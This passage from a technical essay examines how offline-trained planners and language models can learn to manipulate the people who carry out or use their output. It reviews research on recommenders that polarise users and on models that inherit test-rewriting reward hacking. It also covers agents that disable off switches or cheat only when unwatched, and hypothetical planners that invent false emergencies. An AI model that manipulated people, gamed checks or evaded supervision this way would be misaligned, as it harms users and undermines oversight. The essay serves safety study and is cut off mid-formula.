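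This is good evidence that a planner can learn an influence tactic from a closed log that contains no successful example of it. The evidence that the partner's conduct improved over time is weaker. Hong and colleagues show that teams earned much more in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but some of that rise would happen anyway, because no team can deliver anything until its first soup has cooked.

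### Changing the partner's strategy

The second experiment studied longer-lasting influence, and this time the log contained attempts at it. Hong and colleagues recorded 20 episodes in each of two more open kitchens, where players could block each other. Tomato soups counted double, but only one player knew this. The other player knew only that they were missing some information, which encouraged the informed player to try to steer them.

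Hong and colleagues then gave the agent a way to recognise its partner's current strategy. A small network compresses the last four states of the game into eight numbers that represent this strategy, and it is trained so that the numbers predict the partner's next move. The values that CQL learns depend on these numbers, and so do the agent's moves.

With the same ten people as partners, this agent did better than an imitator and much better than a plain CQL agent. It also outscored an adapted version of LILI, an older method for modelling a partner, and an agent that received the recent history without the separate training on strategies. In one game, it blocked its partner's path to the onions until the partner turned towards the tomatoes, then went back to its own work.

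When the partner was a script that always fetched onions, all the agents scored about the same. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that their agent had no advantage when working on its own, and that its better results with people came from changing what those people did. The first conclusion is sound. The second is less certain, because an agent that only adapted to its partner's intentions would also lose its advantage with a script that always does the same thing. The blocking makes influence the more likely explanation for at least part of the gain.

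Both experiments took place in a small game with simple rules, and the agents' influence was supposed to help the team. Hong and colleagues warn that an agent with the wrong objective could use such influence to make people's results worse. They also left open whether one agent could both invent a new tactic and use it to change a partner's strategy.

The agents in the kitchen could influence people only by moving around and placing objects, whereas a planner does so mainly through language. In a later study, *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained conversational agents to provide mental health support and to persuade people to give money to charity. Their logs contained little good persuasion, so they added simulated conversations. A language model read each finished conversation and suggested better things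 the agent could have said at various points. A second model, trained on the recorded conversations, wrote how the person might have responded from there, and a language model scored the result. The simulated people were often too easy to win over, so the researchers generated some of the continuations with a version of the second model trained only on the worst-scoring quarter of the conversations.

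The agents were then trained offline on the combined log with a value-based method. According to the paper, imitation would succeed only occasionally, whereas a planner that combines strategies from several conversations can reliably steer towards success. In a user study with real people, the agents did much better than existing ones. Their training data included imagined people as well as recorded ones, but no one's responses to the finished agents.

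### Recommenders that learn from recorded clicks

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested whether a recommender system would learn from a log to change what its users like. They simulated the users because nobody can directly measure how much a real user's preferences have changed.

The log held 10,000 sequences of ten recommendations and choices from a mixture of earlier recommenders. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on three-quarters of the log as a world model of the user, to predict what a user would prefer, and therefore choose, next. They then used reinforcement learning to train a new recommender on this model, without any contact with the simulated users whose clicks were in the log. For comparison, they also trained a recommender directly on those users, which gave it execution feedback.

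They scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time of the choice, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. If the first score is high and the other two are low, the recommender has made users like things they would not otherwise have liked.

| Total engagement, judged by | Trained on live users | Trained from the log | Trained from the log, with a penalty |
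|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 7.49 | 6.40 | 5.48 |
| Initial preferences | −0.08 | −1.24 | 5.61 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | −1.83 | 4.43 |

The recommender was less effective without execution feedback, with an engagement of 6.40 instead of 7.49, but it was no less manipulative. The items users ended up choosing were worth even less by their initial preferences than those chosen under the recommender with live feedback.

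The penalty in the last column adds the second and third scores to the training objective with equal weight. It reduced engagement by about 14 per cent and removed most of the shift. The designers had to decide which changes in people were acceptable before they could penalise the rest. Carroll and colleagues admit that their answer is conservative, and that a system that protected only initial preferences would act to keep people from ever changing their minds.

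Using the log to check a planner before deployment can also give misleading results. The model of the user correctly ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised, manipulative one, but it overestimated the manipulative one's score on the third measure, predicting 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83.

Carroll and colleagues built the simulation so that a recommender would benefit from influencing users. The simulated users choose more predictably when their preferences lie in certain regions, and a recommender can score higher by moving their preferences there. The researchers also assumed they knew how preferences turn into choices. The experiment shows that a recommender can learn from a log to use an opportunity for influence, but it can't show how often such opportunities arise.

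Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, describe in more detail the tactic a recommender may find. Their system shows a simulated user a sequence of 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist and right-wing sources. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, the system showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles to find out their views. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it gained clicks from their increased polarisation. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It did not use this tactic on centrists, because they could not be polarised in the simulation.

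This recommender learned by trial and error on the simulated users, so it had execution feedback. But Q-learning can also run on a closed log, and a log that covered the same situations and articles would have led to much the same value estimates. Polarising users raised the rewards only slightly. A simple policy that recommended at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with the source that had received the most clicks got similar rewards, yet repeated training runs kept producing the polarising policy. A small advantage in the log may therefore be enough for a planner to learn to influence users.

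Kasirzadeh and Evans also say that a recommender exploits its influence if, in some situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect users' preferences. By this test, the value maximiser trained on the 1,000 jobs exploits its influence on the crew. If pressure had no effect, both types of plan would have succeeded half the time, and the planner would not have learned to prefer either.

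### Conduct that language models inherit

A planner that writes plans in ordinary language will probably start from a language model. Developers often train these models further to imitate recorded examples of good work, which is usually called supervised fine-tuning. If some of the recorded work is dishonest, the model may learn the dishonesty too. Experiments so far have studied cheating on automated tests rather than pressure on people, but the problem is similar because in both cases the log contains bad conduct that scored well.

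In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle in two files. One contains some numbers and a target that the model has to make by combining them. The other contains the program that checks the answer. The model can edit both files, so it can earn its reward by solving the puzzle or by rewriting the check so that it always passes.

They collected about 16,000 solutions from a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer. Following common practice, they kept only the 15,599 solutions that passed the check. Because successful cheats also pass the check, about 1.2 per cent of the remaining solutions, or fewer than 200, were cheats.

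After fine-tuning on these examples, the models almost never cheated, roughly as expected from imitating a log in which 1.2 per cent of the examples were cheats. Khalifa and colleagues then trained them further with online reinforcement learning, which rewarded them for passing the check. By the end, two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, cheated in more than 96 per cent of cases. Neither learned to cheat under the same online training without the earlier examples.

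Llama 3.1 8B, however, hardly cheated even after the contaminated examples, and two smaller models had cheating rates below 20 per cent. One of these, Llama 3.2 3B, reached about 80 per cent in another experiment, in which cheats made up at least 5 per cent of 2,000 examples. The other small models in that experiment generally cheated earlier and more often when the share of cheats was larger.

The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, almost always disabled the check. Qwen2.5-3B, which had discovered cheating during online training without examples, changed the target number to one it could reach.

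The order of events matters most for a planner, because the log's effect may appear only later. A utility that tested its planner right after offline training might find that its plans put hardly any pressure on the people who carry them out, and conclude that the log had done no harm. If the utility later let the planner learn from its own results, the few examples of pressure in the log could be enough for it to start using pressure more often.

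### Removing bad conduct from the log

The utility could try to prevent all this by removing the pressuring plans before training. Suppose its reviewers find 90 of the 100 and miss ten, eight of which were successful. The imitator then pressures the crew in 1.1 per cent of its plans instead of 10, and the model conditioned on success does so in 1.7 per cent instead of 15.1. For these two models, filtering reduces the rate of pressuring roughly in proportion to the share of pressuring plans removed.

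The value maximiser behaves as before. Without pessimism, a single remaining success can make pressure look best. With a penalty of two standard errors, the ten remaining cases still give pressure a score of 0.55 against 0.47, so the planner pressures every crew. If the reviewers find 95 cases and miss five, four of them successful, the score drops to 0.44 and the planner stops applying pressure. Filtering and pessimism can therefore work well together, since the filter only has to make influence rare enough in the log for the penalty to outweigh its apparent advantage.

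Experimental evidence supports filtering. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) describes a small language model trained on mathematics problems with a loophole. It solved only 5.7 per cent of test problems without exploiting the loophole, compared with 48.4 per cent for the same model trained without it. Removing the recorded attempts suspected of exploiting the loophole, then fine-tuning on the rest, made the model exploit it less and solve more problems legitimately.

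*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a harder test. The log recorded leading language models attempting programming tasks and cheating in half of the attempts. When every cheat was removed from the log, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on it cheated on fewer than about 5 per cent of tasks. Filtering with an imperfect monitor left the rate higher. But when given a prompt designed to elicit cheating, the model trained on the perfectly filtered log cheated about 30 per cent of the time, the same as before this training. Removing the cheats kept the model from learning them from the log but did not remove what it already knew about cheating. The paper's method, which aims to confine the unwanted behaviour to a part of the network that developers can then remove, brought the rate to zero without reducing the number of correct solutions.

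A planner that starts from a language model is in the same position. It will have been trained on text about false deadlines and flattery before it is trained on any work orders, and cleaning the utility's log cannot remove what it learned from that text.

Filtering by conduct can also miss something in how the recorded work was done. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems and an instruction that encouraged cheating, and kept only the solutions that didn't cheat. They then removed the instruction and trained models on these 146 solutions. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot before training, cheated less, but still more than when the instruction was kept during training.

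The discussion under *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* offers a likely reason. The recorded solutions included the model's reasoning, which mentioned a test case in about half of them and stated an intention to pass the tests in about a third. A model that imitates this reasoning learns to think about the tests even though every final answer is honest. One commenter guessed that most of the effect would disappear if the model were trained only on the answers, and the authors agreed that this was worth testing. Another suspected that some cheating solutions had remained in the training data. The first author replied that she had read many of the samples herself and removed two or three cheats that the automated judge had missed.

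At a utility, the equivalent would be a log that includes the dispatchers' notes. If a dispatcher considered threatening the crew with penalties and decided against it, a note recording that reasoning would pass any filter that checks only the plan the crew received.

### Influence that no filter would find

Stitching is a more serious problem for filtering, because the parts of an influence tactic can be innocent. Suppose the reviewers have removed every pressuring plan, and the following episodes remain:

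- A dispatcher books a second job for a crew by mistake, which makes the crew late. The crew then puts off the pump repair, for a return of 0.
- A storm has made a crew late. It repairs a pump in four hours, for a return of −4 + 20 = 16.
- A crew that is on time repairs a pump in five hours, for a return of 15.

The Bellman update gives "repair the pump" a value of 16 for a late crew and 15 for one that is on time. Booking a second job has a reward of 0 and makes the crew late, so its value is 0 + 16 = 16. The planner learns to double-book crews to hurry them. A reviewer who read all three episodes would find a clerical error, a storm and an ordinary repair. Pessimism wouldn't help if late crews and double bookings were common, because it depends on how much evidence there is for each step.

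This works the same way as the example of the plate on the counter, but the purpose is less friendly. To prevent it by filtering the log, reviewers would have to remove the evidence that crews work faster when they are running late. A planner could also use that fact to avoid overloading crews.

Imitating only decent episodes is a better defence. An imitator of the filtered log would double-book a crew about as often as the dispatchers did by mistake. A return-conditioned model would probably not find the tactic either, since no recorded episode combines a double booking with a high return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that such models cannot stitch together parts of different episodes. This is usually a weakness, but here it would protect the crew, though less so if the developers added a learned value function.

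Imitation also rules out the harmless uses of stitching, such as joining a dismantled pump in one episode to a new bearing in another. A planner that imitates the 900 plain plans in the log of 1,000 jobs succeeds half of the time, slightly less often than the dispatchers did.

A penalty like the one Carroll and colleagues used would target the influence itself instead of its traces in the log. The utility could score each plan by how long the job would take a crew that felt no extra urgency. Double-booking would then get no credit for the hour it saves, while the new bearing would keep its advantage. But someone would have to think of urgency in advance, and the planner would need a model of how urgency affects crews. If that model came from the same log, it could be wrong in the same way as the user model that scored a manipulative recommender at 1.48 instead of −1.83.

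## Does it matter whether the log records the proposed plan or the action taken?

Developers can log either the text of each plan or the step the crew took as the action. Their choice partly determines what the planner can learn about influencing its crews.

### One job, two rows

Suppose a dispatcher at the water utility orders an overhaul of a vibrating pump. The crew has no crane, so it runs the pump at half speed instead, and the pump fails within thirty days. The row is (vibrating, order an overhaul, failed) if the log records the plan as the action, or (vibrating, run at half speed, failed) if it records the step the crew took.

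If the log records plans, the crew is part of the environment. A plan's value then includes the chance that the crew will follow it, so wording that persuades more crews raises that value. A log of steps doesn't record the crew's refusal, so the failure counts against running at half speed. The planner learns which steps work, but not how to get a crew to take them.

In a new hypothetical log of 1,000 jobs on vibrating pumps, crews that didn't follow the plan always ran the pump at half speed, which succeeded 30 per cent of the time. This example assumes that the refusals were unrelated to the pump's condition, since a hidden factor that affected both refusals and outcomes would bias the estimates.

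| Plan | Orders | Followed | Success if followed | Success overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the bearing | 400 | 200 | 90% | 60% |
| Replace the bearing, with a false emergency | 100 | 80 | 85% | 74% |
| Grease the bearing | 300 | 270 | 60% | 57% |
| Overhaul the pump | 200 | 20 | 95% | 36.5% |

A planner that maximises value on the log of plans declares a false emergency every time. The log of steps records both kinds of replacement order as the same action, which succeeded in 248 of 280 jobs, or 88.6 per cent. Overhauls succeeded in 19 of 20 jobs, so a planner using this log orders an overhaul for every pump. Crews follow one in ten of these orders, and 36.5 per cent of the jobs succeed, the worst result in the table.

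Pessimism helps a little here, because a step that crews usually refuse is rare in a log of the steps taken. With a penalty of two standard errors, the overhaul still scores slightly higher than the replacement, at 85.3 per cent against 84.8. With a penalty of three, it scores lower, at 80.4 per cent against 82.9.

If the log records the steps taken instead of the proposed plan, the planner can't learn how to influence whether a crew accepts a plan, but it can still learn other ways to influence crews. For example, if booking a second job for a crew counts as a step, the planner can still learn that double-booked crews work faster.

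### Intended and executed policies

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied what happens to reinforcement learning when something changes an agent's actions before they take effect. They add to the Markov decision process a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that action *a* takes place in state *s* when the agent's policy is $\pi$. They call the intended policy, $\pi$, the *virtual* policy and the executed one the *empirical* policy. At the utility, the planner intends an overhaul, but the crew, represented by $P_A$, chooses half speed instead nine times out of ten. Because $P_A$ may depend on the whole policy, it can also represent a supervisor who inspects an agent's network before letting it act.

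An agent can avoid such interference by steering towards states where there is less of it, for example by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch in advance. If training tends to favour this, Langlois and Everitt say there is an *adversarial state incentive*. An agent can also avoid triggering the interference through its choice of policy, perhaps by looking cooperative to whoever inspects it. If training tends to favour that, there is an *adversarial policy incentive*.

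Which of these incentives arises depends on what the learning algorithm is solving for. Langlois and Everitt analyse four objectives. Three of them estimate the value of an executed action with an equation of the form

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],$$

and differ only in how they calculate *V*, the value of the next state. Reward maximisation has no such equation. It tries out whole policies and keeps those with the highest total reward.

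| Objective | Value of the next state | Algorithm tested | Response to interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman optimality | The best action's value | Q-learning | Ignores it |
| Virtual policy value | Average over intended actions | Virtual Sarsa | Ignores it |
| Empirical policy value | Average over executed actions | Empirical Sarsa | Steers towards states with less costly interference |
| Reward maximisation | Not used | Evolution strategies | Avoids it through states and through the policy itself |

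The proof for Bellman optimality takes a few lines. $P_A$ appears nowhere in the equations, so they have the same solution as they would in a world where every action takes place as intended. The agent trains amid constant interference and ends up with the policy that would be best without it. The same holds for the virtual policy value. The empirical policy value does use $P_A$, but only for later steps. An agent with this objective expects interference in the future and ignores it for the action it is choosing now. (In some environments the empirical equations have no solution at all.)

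### What the agents did

Langlois and Everitt tested the four algorithms on a small task with a supervisor. The agent first chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality. In either, it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the scoring. Honest work earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the real agent abort, for a reward of −3.

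Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa agents chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor stopped them and they scored −3. The Empirical Sarsa agent chose the simulation, where nobody would stop it, and scored 1 by exploiting the flaw. The evolution strategies agent worked honestly in the simulation but exploited the flaw in reality, and scored 3. These scores leave out the 10 per cent of the time when the task sends the agent to the place it did not choose, to ensure exploration. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable to the others, despite their low rewards, because their agents' behaviour makes the flaw in the scoring obvious to the supervisor.

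Ignoring interference can make an agent safer in one task and less safe in another. The researchers also used two grid tasks that Leike and colleagues had designed in 2017. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its moves are then random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the off switch alone but drank the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided the whisky but disabled the switch, so no algorithm did the right thing in both tasks. Virtual Sarsa's off-switch result is the least certain, because individual runs fluctuated between strategies late in training.

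Leike and colleagues saw Q-learning ignore interference and Sarsa respond to it, and they suspected that this was because Q-learning is off-policy and Sarsa is on-policy. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns on-policy, from actions that its own current policy brings about, yet has been proven to reach the same end point as Q-learning. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, and they reached different policies in the task with the supervisor. Knowing that a planner learned off-policy is therefore not enough to predict whether it will try to get around its executors. One also has to know which action each row of the log contains and which action the algorithm uses to value the next state.

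### From interaction to a closed log

All of these agents learned by interaction, and the proofs that Q-learning and Sarsa converge assume that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. No closed log meets that condition, so applying the results to offline planners is an inference. For Q-learning the inference is a small one, because the update uses a state, an executed action, a reward and a next state. The table of pump repairs shows the expected outcome: training a Q-learner on the steps crews took gives it no incentive to favor plans that crews will accept.

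The inference is weaker for other offline methods. When its parameter $\tau$ is 0.5, Implicit Q-Learning values the next state by averaging over the recorded actions. If the log records what crews did, this average includes the results of their past refusals, much as in Empirical Sarsa. The planner could then come to prefer situations in which crews had refused less. Raising $\tau$ towards 1 brings the method closer to Q-learning and should weaken that preference. Pure reward maximisation isn't possible offline, because someone has to carry out each candidate policy to find its total reward.

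Langlois and Everitt also show how to deliberately make Q-learning account for modifications to the agent's actions. If the agent observes its action as it was before the modification, Q-learning treats the interference as an ordinary part of how states change, and the agent would avoid the whisky. Recording plans instead of steps has the same effect at the utility, so the planner learns to declare false emergencies.

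That conversion works only when the interference depends on what the policy does in the current state, as when a crew reacts to the plan in front of it. It fails when a crew distrusts the planner because of its plans for other jobs, since no single row would capture that reaction. A closed log also records only how crews responded to dispatchers, and crews may respond differently to the same words when a machine has written them.

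### The price of assuming obedience

A planner trained on executed steps behaves as if crews will do whatever it proposes. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, argue that most algorithmic advice rests on this assumption and that the assumption can be expensive. They cite a field experiment at a car-parts retailer in which merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71.24 per cent of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77 per cent. But overriding increased the retailer's profits on products in their growth stage. Warehouse workers at Alibaba also improved on an algorithm's recommendations by fitting some orders into smaller boxes, because the algorithm ignored that some items fold.

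Their model has an existing practice $\pi_{\text{base}}$, a recommended policy $\pi_{\text{alg}}$, and an adherence level $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The policy that people carry out is

$$\pi_{\text{eff}} = \theta\, \pi_{\text{alg}} + (1-\theta)\, \pi_{\text{base}}.$$

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that even rare deviations from a plan can make the result arbitrarily worse than following either policy alone. Suppose a plan tells a crew to take the backup pump out of service and then rebuild the main one. Carrying out the whole plan returns 15. If the crew does only the first part and then goes back to its usual routine, a district loses its water and the return is −1,000. With a 5 per cent chance of that, the expected return is 0.95 × 15 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −35.75. Leaving the main pump at half speed would have returned 0.

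Grand-Clément and Pauphilet choose the recommendations that work best at the actual adherence level, $\theta$, which an ordinary solver for Markov decision processes can do. In the basic version $\theta$ is a constant, so the planner accounts for refusals but gains nothing by wording its plans to prevent them. But a constant also implies that crews are as likely to accept a plan that needs a missing crane as one that needs a dab of grease. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet correct this by extending the model to let adherence vary with the recommended action. If the action is the text of a plan, though, this extension also gives the planner a reason to choose whatever text crews obey most.

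It can be harmless to take into account whether workers will accept a plan. The researchers who studied Alibaba's warehouses also changed the recommended box for orders where workers were more likely than not to overrule the recommendation. Non-adherence fell by 19.3 per cent and packing time by 4.5 per cent. A planner should be free to adapt its plans to its crews in this way but not to frighten them, and separating the two is difficult.

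### Fixing the crew's response at its default

Several researchers have tried to score an AI on outcomes while ignoring one path by which its decisions affect them. Jessica Taylor formalised an idea of Chris Olah's in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016). In Taylor's example, people press an AI's shutdown button if it makes ten paperclips, but it could instead destroy the button and make nine. If the AI treats the state of the button as independent of its choice, it gains nothing by destroying the button. However, the only optimal policy under this rule is to choose randomly between shutting down at once and making ten paperclips, each with probability one half in Taylor's example. The true score is zero either way, because shutting down produces no paperclips, and making ten leads people to press the button, after which the paperclips don't count.

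Taylor's rule takes the button's probabilities from the AI's own policy. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, takes them from a fixed default action instead. Let *b* be the variable through which the agent should not exert influence, $\hat a$ the default action and *S* the score. Leaving out the history, on which every term also depends, the agent chooses the action *a* that maximises

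$$\sum_{\beta} P(b = \beta \mid \hat a)\; \mathbb{E}[S \mid b = \beta,\, a].$$

With *a* in place of $\hat a$, this would be the ordinary expected score. The counterfactual oracle is the special case in which *b* is whether people read the answer.

At the utility, *b* is whether the crew follows the plan, and the default is the plain order to replace the bearing, which crews follow half the time. The plain order scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 60 per cent. As intended, the false emergency scores lower, at 0.5 × 85 + 0.5 × 30 = 57.5 per cent, because the formula gives it no credit for persuading more crews but still counts the worse results of hurried work.

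The overhaul, however, scores 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 30 = 62.5, so the planner orders overhauls. A different default acceptance rate wouldn't help, because every refused plan in this log led to the same half speed and 30 per cent. The formula therefore ranks plans by how well they work when crews follow them, whatever fixed rate it uses. Leaving a plan's effect on acceptance out of the score removes the reward for pressuring crews, but it also removes the reward for proposing plans that crews can carry out.

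The formula also has a loophole. A comment under *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, an earlier post by Armstrong, describes an AI that enters a lottery and presses its own shutdown button if it loses. The overall probability of a press can stay the same, but whenever the button isn't pressed, the AI has won. A planner could do something similar by writing "follow this plan only if the shaft is undamaged". Suppose one shaft in ten is undamaged and the repair then always holds, while the other pumps run at half speed and succeed 30 per cent of the time. The true success rate is 37 per cent, but the formula gives 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65, which is higher than for any plan in the table.

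In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) found the same weakness in agents that learn their reward function. In their chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards assigned to heads and tails. Each colour still has a one-half chance of being the rewarded one, but the agent now earns its reward by losing, which is much easier. Holding the probabilities fixed is therefore too weak a requirement. They propose the stronger requirement that the reward function depend only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot control.

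The problem in the pump example comes from conditioning. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues, 2022) uses a farmer's sprinkler to explain how conditioning on an action differs from setting it. The days when the sprinkler happened to run for ten minutes are a selected group, because the season affects both the sprinkler and the rain. If the farmer set it to ten minutes every day, the results would cover all days. Armstrong's formula uses the results from crews who happened to follow a plan, so a cleverly worded condition can limit those results to easy pumps. If crews had to follow the same plan on every pump, the results would also include pumps with damaged shafts.

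### Cutting a narrower path

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use interventions of this kind. They divide the state into a robust part and a *delicate* part *Z*, for which it is hard to specify a reward and which deliberate action can easily damage. A user's political beliefs are an example. The agent maximises

$$U_{Z_{\bar a},\, a},$$

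the score that would follow from action *a* if the delicate part developed as it would have under a default action $\bar a$. No path then leads from the decision through *Z* to the score, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on *Z*.

Their example is an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. If training holds the person's position at "on the path", the short way earns nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent will use the short way. Similarly, a planner could take advantage of a crew delayed by a storm, but it would earn nothing by double-booking a crew to delay it.

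For the pumps, the useful choice of *Z* is the crew's sense of urgency, with acceptance left free to vary. Suppose the false emergency works only by making crews feel hurried. If urgency were held at its level under a plain order, crews would follow the emergency order half the time and do the work with normal care, for a score of 60 per cent. Greasing would still score 57 per cent and the overhaul 36.5 per cent, because the missing crane still counts. The planner would no longer prefer the overhaul. A false emergency would score the same as a plain order, so the objective would give the planner no reason to write one, but would not discourage it either.

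### Whether a log holds the data

Armstrong's formula needs a log of the plan, the crew's response and the outcome, so recording only plans or only steps is not enough. The formula also requires that any response possible under the default be possible under every other plan. If no crew had ever followed an overhaul order, the success rate of followed overhaul orders would be undefined. In the example, the 95 per cent figure is based on twenty jobs, although dispatchers ordered two hundred.

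The path-specific version also needs a record of urgency, which few work orders contain. To set the default, Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating what a trusted policy would have done to the delicate state, writing a rule for how that state normally changes, or freezing it at its present value. All three require a way to observe the state, which the researchers acknowledge is hard for psychological states such as beliefs.

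Even a log with all these columns may lack the combination that matters, a crew that reads a false emergency and stays calm. *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) illustrates the problem with a mobile game that matches new players against stronger ones. A player who loses to an opponent with an expensive mace comes to overrate maces and also learns how to use one. The designers have the system predict purchases as if the player's opinion of the mace had not changed, but in the data the opinion and the skill always change together. A model that attributes the purchase to the opinion will stop promoting the mace, while one that attributes it to the skill fits the data equally well and will go on promoting the mace as before. Similarly, a model of the crews could attribute the higher acceptance rate to the word "emergency" itself, and holding urgency fixed would then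 change nothing.

One of the researchers behind *Agent Incentives* agreed that the agent may still influence such a variable as a side effect. Armstrong replied that the problem is more dangerous, because the agent can learn to behave exactly as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose.

Better logging is not enough for plans with several steps. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single time step, even experiments cannot identify path-specific effects without further assumptions. If a crew leaves a pump half dismantled on Monday, that affects Wednesday's repair directly, and also indirectly by making Wednesday's crew feel hurried. Trials can measure the combined effect of Monday's plan, but separating the two paths requires assumptions or a simulator. A utility would have to build its simulator of crews largely from the same log.

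Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever it shows them. Holding preferences at a default during scoring reduced the drift in those preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some. Removing the incentive to change a delicate state is enough only if the state is *stable*, meaning that behavior not aimed at changing it is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues know of no general way to prove stability. Crews may not be stable, since even an honest and accurate plan for a dangerous job can make people rush.

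## What does it cost never to see one's own plans carried out?

A planner that gets no execution feedback keeps making the same mistakes. For single decisions that the training log covers well, this may do very little harm. The harm can grow steeply with the number of steps that depend on one another, and it is hardest to notice when executors treat the planner's plans differently from the plans in the log. Developers also struggle to measure the harm unless someone carries out a few of the planner's plans.

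### Three kinds of shift

*Distribution shift* is the difference between the logged data and what the planner encounters or produces in use. At the water utility, the situations, the plans or the crews can differ from those in the log.

New situations arise when the utility installs a type of pump that no dispatcher has dealt with, or when the planner's own plans create conditions the dispatchers never faced. For example, if the dispatchers always finished one pump before starting another, the log has no rows with two pumps dismantled at once. A planner that overlaps jobs to save travel time will soon have to plan with two pumps dismantled.

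To do better than the dispatchers, the planner must sometimes depart from the plans they wrote, and pessimism limits these departures.

New responses arise when crews react differently to the same words because a machine wrote them. In the log of 1,000 jobs on vibrating pumps, crews followed half of the plain orders to replace a bearing, and 60 per cent of those jobs succeeded. If crews follow only 30 per cent of such orders from the planner, but still follow 90 per cent of its orders to grease the bearing, replacement orders succeed 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 30 = 48 per cent of the time and greasing orders 57 per cent. The planner still goes on ordering replacements. Pessimism doesn't help, because the log contains 400 of these orders, enough to make the estimate look reliable. A larger log from the same dispatchers wouldn't help either.

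Ni and colleagues make a similar distinction between gaps in a log's coverage and conditions that change after the recording. A change in the crews' responses is of the second kind, but it is unusual because deploying the planner causes it. The utility can measure this change by giving crews some of the planner's plans or, less honestly, by telling them that a machine wrote the dispatchers' plans.

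### How small errors add up

If a planner has a 1 per cent chance at each step of leaving familiar situations, and cannot return to them, it stays in them throughout a 100-step plan with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. If the chance per step is 0.5 per cent, the probability rises to 0.61. For a 500-step plan at 1 per cent per step, it is below 0.01.

The damage can grow faster than the length of the plan. Let $\epsilon$ be the chance of an error at each step and *T* the number of steps, and suppose that an error costs one point for the step where it happens and one for every later step. An error at step *t* then costs *T* − *t* + 1 points, so the expected loss is at most

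$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \epsilon\,(T-t+1) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

This limit grows roughly with the square of *T*. With $\epsilon$ at 0.01, it is 0.55 points for ten steps, 2.1 for twenty and 50.5 for a hundred. The argument is the core of a classic result about imitation that goes back to Ross and Bagnell in 2010. An imitator may copy an expert almost perfectly in the situations the expert visits, but its few errors take it to situations where it has no examples to copy. Ni and colleagues describe the same compounding of errors as a practical bottleneck in offline reinforcement learning.

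The loss can be smaller than this. If the planner always returns to familiar situations within three steps, the loss over a hundred steps is at most 3 points instead of 50.5. Crews can help with this recovery because they may skip a step that makes no sense or phone the depot, so a maintenance plan can work despite errors that would make a game-playing system fail. But it is uncertain how many of the planner's errors crews will catch, because the log only shows how they dealt with the dispatchers' errors.

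A planner that writes text can also drift as it writes, since each word depends on the words before it. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization*, measured this in language models during online reinforcement learning. The model being trained differed only slightly from the version that had written the training text. The two gave fairly similar probabilities for single tokens (words or parts of words) throughout, but the ratio of their probabilities for all the text so far moved further from 1 as the text grew. Two standard training methods eventually collapsed as responses grew longer. An offline planner may differ from its dispatchers much more than these two versions differed from each other, so its drift could be worse, although Cai and colleagues did not test that.

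### What coverage can guarantee

How many rows does a log need before developers can be sure of a good policy? The usual answers start from a measure of coverage called *concentrability*. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of the log's rows with state *s* and action *a*, and let $\nu(s,a)$ be the probability that some policy reaches that state and takes that action at a particular step. The log has a concentrability of *C* if

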